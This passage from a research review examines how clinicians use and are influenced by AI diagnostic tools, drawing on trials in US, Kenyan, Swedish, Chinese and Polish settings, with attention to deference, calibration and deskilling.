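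This is weak evidence of defensive reliance. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so the 5.5-point difference in responses to false alarms amounts to about two decisions out of 40. The radiologists also faced no legal risk, and they may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, because the researchers had told them that senior colleagues would compare their performance. The effect could be larger in a hospital, though, where a real lawsuit is far more frightening than a record kept by an experimenter.

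Deleting the AI's results could make radiologists freer to disagree with false alarms, but it would also destroy evidence that a patient might need to show that the software had found his cancer and the radiologist had dismissed it. A hospital could instead keep the results and ask radiologists to record why they disagreed, so that a jury could consider those reasons along with the flag and the missed diagnosis.

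## When working with AI improves diagnosis

When a chatbot is better at diagnosis than a doctor, it can help her only if she gets its best answer and can tell when to believe it. Trials that gave doctors a chatbot have had mixed results, and how the doctors used it may explain some of the difference.

### Giving physicians a chatbot

In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues published a trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half the physicians could use GPT-4, OpenAI's LLM, along with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 then scored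 the answers.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% CI −4 to 8 percentage points after adjustment). When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases themselves, its median score was 92%.

The physicians may have seen good answers and rejected them, as the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment often did, or they may never have seen answers that good. The researchers had carefully worked out how to present the cases to GPT-4, whereas the physicians had no training in this and could type whatever they liked.

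*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) gave 92 physicians a different kind of problem, in which most questions were about what to do for a patient and often had no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a 2-centimetre lung lump by chance might order a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, or only repeat the scans if the patient doesn't have long to live. The physicians worked through up to five cases, learning more about each patient as the case went on.

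Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% CI 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time the physicians who used it roughly matched it.

The scoring may account for part of the gain. Graders gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, so a physician who wrote more had more chances to score. Adjusting for answer length reduced the lead to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but adjusting for time left a lead of 5.4 points. Their answers were apparently no safer. Graders thought 7.7% of them could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the answers from physicians without GPT-4.

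The 2024 trial was too small to rule out a gain of 8 points, so its result is compatible with the gain that Goh and colleagues found a year later.

### An AI that compares its answers with the doctor's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether physicians would do better with a chatbot designed to work with them. They kept the six cases and the scoring from the 2024 trial but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to diagnose the patient independently, set its diagnoses beside the physician's, criticise each one, and invite the physician to discuss the case.

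The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the chat, saw the AI's opinion, and then gave their own. They could then choose whether to see the comparison. The 43 physicians in the AI-second group answered using their usual resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. After seeing the AI's opinion and the comparison, they kept or changed their answers.

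| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The article's abstract gives the AI 90% instead of 87%. The 90% is probably the AI's median, which the discussion gives as 89.5%, rounded and placed beside the physicians' averages. The 87% is the fairer comparison because it is also an average. It is based on only 30 of the AI's responses. Neither group of physicians clearly did better or worse than the AI alone.

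Much of the improvement came from fewer very poor answers. In the AI-second group, after physicians saw the AI's opinion, their points for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### How the physicians and the AI influenced each other

Physicians in the AI-second group more often wrote to the AI as if it were a person. One told it, "Yes, that is a great thought", and others thanked it for its help. Everett and colleagues suggest that the order of work influences how clinicians relate to AI.

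A simpler explanation is that the AI had just commented on these physicians' answers, and people usually respond to comments on their work. The AI-second group also included more physicians who wrote nothing beyond what the task required (14 of 43, compared with 3 of 27 in the AI-first group). All 14 still changed an answer after reading the AI's opinion, so an AI can influence physicians who don't converse with it.

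The researchers devised their categories for this language after the conversations and reported the difference between the groups without a statistical test. The friendlier group scored no higher than the other, so the trial provides no evidence that addressing AI like a colleague improves diagnosis.

The physicians' answers to the questionnaire don't show how they thought of the AI either. Almost all of them agreed that, in the article's words, "the tool provided a valuable collaborative experience", which is consistent with seeing the AI as a tool or as an adviser. They had also volunteered for a trial of AI, so they probably liked it more than most doctors do.

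The physicians also influenced the AI in this trial, even though it was instructed to analyse each case before considering their answers. The AI's list contained all three of a physician's first diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had already received them, compared with 3% when it hadn't.

The researchers got the 3% figure by comparing the AI's lists from the AI-first group with answers from physicians in the other group, which the AI couldn't have seen. The sample covered only two of the six patients, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

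The AI listed five diagnoses in each case, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still suggest two others. A hospital could get a more independent opinion by having the AI diagnose the patient in one chat without seeing the physician's answers, then compare the two sets of diagnoses in a second chat.

### Does the trial test a teammate?

The trial can't confirm the suggestion in the article's title that the AI helped because it had changed from a tool into a teammate. Both groups had the version designed to collaborate, and no physicians used the same AI as a plain tool. The AI-first group, which could skip the comparison, did at least as well as the group that had to see it.

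There was also no separate group of physicians without AI, so the 75% is the average score for the AI-second group's own first answers. Those physicians then reviewed each case again with the AI's opinion, and some might have improved their answers without it. They also knew they would get another chance, so they may not have tried their hardest at first. But 75% is close to the 74% median of the 2024 physicians who worked without GPT-4 and had no second chance, so it is probably a fair baseline.

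Everett and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the 2024 result to the collaborative design. GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials, so a better model doesn't explain their larger gain. However, 32% of participants in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later trial.

Experience probably explains only part of the difference. Suppose first-time users gained nothing from GPT-4 in 2024 and all other users gained the same amount. For the average gain to be 2 points, each experienced user would have gained about 3. In a group with 92% experienced users, the average would rise only to about 2.7 points, well short of the 7 and 10 points that Everett and colleagues found. But the 2024 estimate is imprecise, and the true gain could have been much larger than 2 points.

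The instruction to paste in the whole case may matter more than treating the AI as a teammate. The researchers demonstrated pasting in the case at the start of every session, so the AI always had the full history and test results. In the 2024 trial, a physician could ask a one-line question and get a less useful answer. Pasting in the whole case makes just as much sense if the physician treats the AI as a tool.

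A better test would give all physicians the same model and have them paste in the whole case. For a random half, the AI would only list its diagnoses, and for the rest it would also compare and criticise diagnoses. Within each half, the researchers could introduce the AI to some physicians as software and to the others as a colleague. They could then measure how much the criticism and the role each contributed. Everett and colleagues' trial is evidence that physicians do better with this way of working than without AI, whatever they think the AI is.

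### Which opinion should come first?

Everett and colleagues' AI-first group scored 3 points higher overall than the AI-second group, a difference that could be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most, it scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is only modest evidence for putting the AI first.

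Liu and colleagues found something similar when they pooled 52 clinical studies in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. Clinicians who looked at a case and the AI's output at the same time gained more from AI than those who first made their own judgement. Junior clinicians also gained more than senior ones.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two orders on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. The AI, called PULSE, searches medical papers before it gives its final diagnosis. Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone, then read PULSE's output and diagnosed it again. Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start.

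| | First-choice diagnosis correct | Correlation with PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| Junior specialists, PULSE second | 48% to 56% | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Junior specialists, PULSE from the start | 45% to 60% | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Residents, PULSE from the start | 49% to 62% | 0.39 to 0.75 |

PULSE alone was right 57% of the time. Unaided junior specialists averaged 35% and unaided residents 23%, so PULSE seems to have helped in either order.

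The specialists who decided before seeing PULSE's output ended up with diagnoses closer to PULSE's than those who had the output all along, even though committing to a diagnosis first might be expected to make a doctor harder to influence. This is probably because the output was the only new information they had when they returned to a case, so most of their changes would have been towards it.

They also corrected 35% to 47% of the diagnoses they had got wrong, whereas the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment corrected only 10% even when the AI was right. The tasks may explain the difference, because a rare disease can be hard to think of but easier to recognise once it is named. A malignancy score alone doesn't give a dermatologist a new diagnosis to recognise.

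Huang and colleagues think that the physicians who had PULSE from the start used it as one more source of information and kept their own judgement. This didn't clearly make them better than PULSE. Depending on the physician, they were right when PULSE was wrong in 4% to 17% of cases, and wrong when PULSE was right in 7% to 24%. Only 11 physicians took part in this comparison, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which of them had PULSE from the start.

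Seeing the AI's opinion early probably helps most when the AI is usually right. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI outscored unaided physicians by 12 points, so anchoring on its opinion would improve a physician's diagnosis more often than worsen it. The reverse might be true with a less accurate AI. None of these comparisons shows that doctors become more accurate on average by deciding before they see the AI's opinion. The case is stronger for having the AI produce its list before it sees the doctor's answers, because its lists changed so much when it had them.

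### Better than the doctor, or better than both

A doctor can be more accurate with AI than without it, but still no more accurate than the AI alone. Suppose that in 100 cases a GP and an AI are both right in 65, only the GP is right in 10, only the AI is right in 20, and neither is right in 5. The GP alone gets 75 right and the AI alone gets 85. If the GP follows the AI in a random half of the 30 cases where only one of them is right, she gets 80 right on average, which is more than she gets alone but fewer than the 85 she would get by always following the AI.

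To beat the AI, she has to keep more of the 10 correct answers that only she had than she rejects of the 20 that only the AI had. If she keeps 6 and rejects 5, she gets 86 right. If she always chose the correct answer when either of them had it, she would get 95.

People working with AI rarely do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields and found that the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In the clinical studies that Liu and colleagues pooled, AI could improve clinicians' performance, but the combination seldom outperformed both. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion column in the Hindustan Times, apparently describes the same analysis. It reports an average gain of seven percentage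 points over clinicians alone, with fewer than half of the teams outperforming both.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled, and argues that their result looks so bad because most of the experiments were designed with too little attention to human learning. The same criticism could apply to the trials with physicians, since someone who works through a handful of cases in an hour has little chance to learn when the AI is unreliable.

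Another approach is to combine many opinions instead of asking one doctor to weigh an AI's opinion. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AIs did best on written cases. People and AIs made different mistakes, so each could make up for the other's. An AI that copies a doctor's diagnoses loses some of this advantage because it copies her mistakes too.

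### AI in Kenyan clinics

Most of this evidence comes from written cases or short tasks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from clinicians working with AI, but the studies usually measured task performance rather than patient outcomes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 16 clinics that a company called Penda Health owns in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, treat the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a system that sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and returns advice automatically. If something in the notes looks wrong or harmful, the officer gets a red alert.

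The trial didn't measure whether the officers saw AI Consult as a specialist's opinion, as its name suggests, or as an alarm, which its red alerts resemble. In a separate evaluation, they saw it as an aid that complemented their work, which would fit either view.

Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult were more likely than officers with no AI to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% CI 1.28 to 2.36) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71, 95% CI 1.25 to 2.34). These results support having an AI criticise a clinician's work, but the trial didn't test whether criticism is better than a plain list of suggestions. The experts also saw only the notes, so AI Consult may have improved what officers wrote down more than what they did.

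The improvement fits an earlier study in the same clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) reported that clinicians with a nearly identical system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

However, patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officers had AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose officers didn't (2.0%). After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% CI 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. At the largest clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without it.

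Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the effect of AI Consult could range from preventing 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients to causing one more. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so better diagnosis could prevent few failures. Penda Health also audits its officers' work regularly, which may have left less for the AI to improve.

Two weeks may also be too short to see some of the benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the baby home, the defect might not have caused trouble within 14 days, and the trial would then have counted the visit as a success. This is only one case, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

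The officers also left much of the AI's good advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified in only 284 cases.

Those figures imply that the experts disagreed with at least half of the decisions to follow only part of an alert. The sepsis study couldn't show whether such compromises were wise, but the Kenyan reviews suggest that clinicians who compromise often discard good advice. The clinics didn't reward officers for following alerts or penalise them for ignoring alerts. Stronger pressure to follow alerts might have led officers to use more of the good advice, but also to accept more of the 42 alerts that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate.

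## How the answer varies by technology and over time

The red alerts in the Kenyan clinics came from GPT-4o, a model that can also hold a conversation. Whether clinicians treat AI as a tool or an adviser may therefore depend on how a product presents the model as well as on the model itself. The answer may also change as clinicians get used to the product, companies update it, and people who trained with AI join the profession.

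### Five features that could matter

Suppose the GP's scan software changes one feature at a time. At first it gives a score, which she reads like a PSA result. If it gives its conclusion in sentences, the output looks more like a urologist's report. If it can answer questions, she can ask what would count against cancer. If it warns her, unprompted, that a follow-up scan is overdue, it acts as a watchful colleague might. If it can also help with her next patient's rash, it has the breadth of a doctor rather than a test. And if the hospital counts its reading as one of the two that every scan needs, it has a colleague's formal role, even if it only produces a number.

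The table describes typical products. In the last two columns, E marks entries based on evidence and I marks those inferred from the other features.

| Technology | Output | Answers questions? | Takes the initiative? | Breadth | Formal role | How clinicians see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and risk scores | A warning or a number | No | Yes | One risk | Alarm (I) | Tool (I), though interviews about mock alerts were mixed (E) |
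| Older computer-aided detection | Marks on an image | No | Only on images it receives | One kind of abnormality | Prompt to look again (I) | Tool (I) |
| Current image readers | Marks, scores, probabilities | Rarely | Only on images it receives | One kind of image | Prompt, triage or extra reader (E) | Either, depending on the case (E) |
| LLM chatbots | Sentences with reasons | Yes | Rarely | Almost any question | Usually none, but a second opinion in some trials (E) | Often a way to look things up (E), more of an adviser when discussing a case (I) |
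| Agents | Finished steps, such as a drafted referral | Often | Yes | Several linked tasks | Not yet settled (I) | Adviser, or an assistant who does the work (I) |

One of these features can make a system seem like an adviser while another makes it seem like a tool. An alert takes the initiative, as an adviser might, but so does a smoke alarm, which people treat as a tool. The ability to answer questions probably matters most, because a clinician can't discuss an opinion with a system that can't reply. This is also an inference, because none of the experiments described so far varied these features separately and then asked clinicians how they saw the AI.

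### Breast screening: from marks to readings

Older computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram and leaves the radiologist to decide what they are. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* distinguishes this from a newer use of AI, which sorts whole examinations by the risk of cancer. Sorting gives the software more influence because it can determine how many people look at a woman's images.

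Screening programmes have good reason to want this help. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a radiologist may interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with two radiologists reading each mammogram.

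The Swedish MASAI trial tested the newer approach by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

Earlier results were promising. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that 29% more cancers were detected in the AI group and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. But finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. The final analysis, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between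 screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% CI 0.65 to 1.18), despite Lund University's headline of "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, with the limit set in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The top of the confidence interval, 18% more, is just inside that limit.

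The improvement in sensitivity is more convincing (P = .031), but it may partly come from detecting cancers that were growing too slowly to appear within two years. The published rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while only about 11 fewer appeared over the following two years.

MASAI comes close to making AI a second reader. A 44% cut in the number of readings implies that almost nine in ten examinations had one radiologist instead of two, with the software doing part of the second radiologist's work. But a radiologist who disagrees with the software can't discuss the images with it, as she could with a colleague. She can also see its marks while she reads, so her opinion isn't independent of its output.

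Another Swedish project, ScreenTrustCAD, instead used AI as a third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could therefore refer a case for discussion, as a colleague could. *AI software as a third reader* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading.

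These trials show that software that only produces marks and scores can do part of a colleague's job. They measured cancers and workload, but not whether the radiologists thought of the software as a colleague.

### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot's role can change within one conversation. Suppose the GP asks a chatbot what PSA level should worry her in a man of 62, which she could have looked up in a reference book. She then asks whether to refer her patient, and it recommends a referral. She objects that he had a urinary infection last month, and it suggests repeating the test first. By then she is consulting it much as she would consult the urologist.

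The American and Chinese surveys described earlier suggest that many doctors ask a chatbot one question and don't follow up. Others discuss the chatbot's suggestions with it, as some physicians did in Everett and colleagues' study. A survey that measures only whether doctors "use chatbots" would not distinguish between these two groups.

Conversation matters partly because a chatbot's output is harder to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* separates perceptual tasks, such as spotting an abnormality on an image, from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician turns scattered information into a list of diagnoses and a plan. A mark on a mammogram is a single claim, and the radiologist can see where to check it. A management plan may contain a dozen claims about the diagnosis, the drugs, the urgency and the patient's wishes. The GP can check some of these in a guideline, but she may have to ask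 the chatbot to explain others, even if she thinks of it as a tool.

An agent could make questioning harder again. If it collects the patient's results, chooses a guideline and drafts a referral, the GP may see only the letter. She could ask why the agent recommends an urgent appointment, but she is unlikely to ask about a blood test it left out without telling her. Believing the agent acts autonomously might make her warier, but the closest evidence on how people review such work comes from the managers who checked ALEX-3's documents, and they weren't clinicians.

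### What one clinician can learn

In her first week with a chatbot, a GP may test it with odd questions and be impressed by its fluency. After she sees it invent a reference or miss a drug interaction, she may underrate it. With more experience, she could learn that it is good at listing rare diagnoses but poor at judging urgency. She might then treat it as an adviser on rare diagnoses and avoid asking it about urgency.

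The last step is slow. Suppose the chatbot is wrong in 10% of her cases overall but in 40% of those involving pregnant women, who are 5% of her patients. In 100 cases she would see about five pregnant women. There is about a one-in-three chance that the chatbot would be wrong about at most one of them, so she might not notice the weakness. She also has to find out that its answers were wrong, which may take months if it happens at all.

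He, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a faster kind of learning in *Tool and tutor?*, later retitled *Tool and Trainer?*. In their first experiment, 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then classified 30 chest CT scans as benign or malignant. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI during the workshop, while classifying the scans, at both stages or at neither. The AI outlined the nodule (a small lump in the lung), estimated the probability of cancer and listed measurements such as the nodule's volume. It was correct on 25 of the 30 scans.

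In the second experiment, one group of 80 trainees had AI for only the first 15 scans. Another group had a simpler version without the measurements in the workshop, and no AI afterwards. The table gives results for all 30 scans in the first experiment and for the last 15 in the second, when nobody had AI.

| When trainees had AI | Scans correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
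| **First experiment** | | |
| Never | 67.8% | 13.6 points |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 10.2 points |
| While diagnosing only | 75.5% | 7.6 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 6.2 points |
| **Second experiment, last 15 scans** | | |
| Never | 77.8% | 9.3 points |
| For the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 6.6 points |
| Simpler version in the workshop | 82.4% | 9.6 points |

The last column measures calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Trainees rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 50% (a guess) to 100%:

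confidence = 0.5 + (rating − 1) / 18

A trainee with an average rating of 7 therefore had a confidence of 83%. If she got 78% of the scans right, her gap was 5 percentage points. The measure compares averages, so a trainee who was very overconfident on half the scans and very underconfident on the rest could still have no gap.

Trainees who had used AI for the first 15 scans were more accurate and better calibrated on the next 15, which they read without it, than trainees who had never had AI. In this experiment, the trainees seem to have learned something from using AI that lasted for at least those 15 scans.

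While they had the AI, these trainees disagreed with 14% of its correct answers and 76% of its wrong ones. He and colleagues conclude that the trainees were evaluating the AI's answers rather than following them uniformly. But trainees didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and there were only two possible answers, so a trainee who ignored the AI and read the scans well would have produced a similar pattern.

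In the first experiment, trainees who didn't see the AI's answers got 68% of the scans right. If every scan was equally hard for them, their answers would have differed from about 32% of the AI's correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Trainees who had AI only while diagnosing disagreed with 23% of its correct answers and 67% of its wrong ones. The AI therefore seems to have drawn trainees towards its right answers and hardly at all towards its wrong ones. This comparison is rough, because the AI was wrong about only five scans, which may have been unusually easy for people. The Spanish physicians in the simulated consultations showed no such difference between right and wrong answers.

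The trainees were learning to read CT scans, not to judge when an AI is reliable, but the two skills are related. Someone who can read a scan can check the AI's answer against it, and someone who knows how often she is right can better judge when to defer to the AI.

These conditions favoured learning, because the trainees could always see the scan, knew that the AI made mistakes, and could win a cash prize for accuracy. A busy doctor who copies a chatbot's plan into her notes may learn much less.

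### Whether long use weakens skill

Experienced clinicians could also lose skills by relying on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had begun using software to mark polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Once the centres had the software, each colonoscopy was done with or without it depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

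The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (a difference of 6.0 points, 95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

Something other than lost skill might explain the drop in detection. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was no better than before AI was introduced. The software may have made up for only part of the lost skill, but the centres had also become much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload could have lowered detection with and without AI. The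 researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking for polyps.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

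| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists, all experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. When they no longer had it, their detection rate was not clearly different from their original rate, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced endoscopists' detection rate changed little. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to use the software, and report that some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

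The Norwegian results don't rule out a loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced endoscopists includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on some days and worked without it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had got used to searching the bowel less carefully rather than forgotten how to search it.

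A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' performance when they did colonoscopies without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but notes that the study covered one centre and that developers of the software took part. The editorial also says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but that study did not include any.

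Doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software may distract them with tiny growths. But the study was observational, so although the researchers matched the groups, the patients examined without AI may have been more likely to have cancer.

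### What a clinician needs to judge an adviser

A loss of skill would matter even if AI were always available, because a doctor needs some skill to recognise its mistakes. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, describe the change less alarmingly as "skill reallocation". When software reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to the other parts. An endoscopist might search each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole bowel wall and decide which growths matter.

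This could affect her ability to reject the software's false marks differently from her ability to catch the polyps it misses. Every time the software marks something, she practises deciding whether it is a polyp, so she may remain good at rejecting false marks. But when it misses a polyp, she has to find it herself, which she has practised less. In the same set of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far over the bowel wall when they used AI. The endoscopists also mistook normal tissue for polyps more often, so even their ability to reject false marks may suffer.

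The same could happen with a chatbot. The AI in the Lahore trial, for example, suggested ALS for a patient with signs of myasthenia gravis. A doctor who has for years let chatbots list possible diagnoses for her might no longer think of myasthenia gravis unprompted. She could still question the chatbot about ALS, but she would be less likely to name the alternative, and treating AI as an adviser helps only if the clinician still knows enough to disagree with it.

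Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and colleagues reply that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials, so it is too early to say how much practice would be enough.

### New versions and new clinicians

What a clinician learns about an AI can go out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the same mammography software on Norwegian data. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist reads exams that score below 10, so the share of these cancers read by one radiologist would have fallen from about 13%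 to 6.5%. The two versions hardly differed on interval cancers.

After the update, a radiologist who had learned to be suspicious of scores below 10 might therefore be more suspicious than necessary. Trial results also become outdated. MASAI enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and a newer version of the AI already existed when the final results were published in 2026. Chatbots can change more between versions, because a new one may answer in a different style, ask its own questions or carry out tasks that the old one could only describe.

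Clinicians' experience with AI is changing too. In one trial, 32% of physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in a later trial. Doctors who trained with chatbots might see them as ordinary tools, like a stethoscope, or as a natural first place to go for an opinion.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI with those who had trained without it. They concluded that AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but only six endoscopists took part, so a few talented people could have produced the difference.

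Training a whole generation of doctors with the same AI could also make their mistakes more alike. He and colleagues calculated how often a majority vote of three trainees would be right. For trainees who had AI only in the workshop, the vote would be right 73.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% if their errors had been independent. For those who never had AI, the figures were 70.5% and 75.6%. The AI-trained groups were more accurate, but shared mistakes lowered their accuracy slightly more, by 6.4 percentage points compared with 5.1. When trainees had AI while diagnosing, shared mistakes lowered accuracy much less, so the problem isn't inevitable.

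Suppose 20% of a hospital's doctors describe their AI as an adviser this year and 40% do three years later. Individual doctors may have changed their minds with experience, the software may have become more like an adviser, or younger doctors may have replaced older ones. Researchers would need a different comparison to test each explanation.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Closest evidence here |
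|---|---|---|
| Experience | The same clinicians over time, with unchanged software | Norwegian endoscopists, but on detection only |
| New software | Similar clinicians using the old and new versions in the same month | Two mammography versions, without clinicians |
| New clinicians | People at the same career stage, with the same software, who trained with or without AI | Six endoscopists, on quality only |

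Even these comparisons can be misleading. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists worked without AI again an average of 17 months after they started the study, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

None of the studies described here asked the same clinicians, months apart, whether they saw their AI as a tool or an adviser. We therefore don't know whether that view usually changes with use, or in which direction. A hospital could start to find out by asking its doctors the same question before and after each software update, and recording what they do when the AI disagrees with them.
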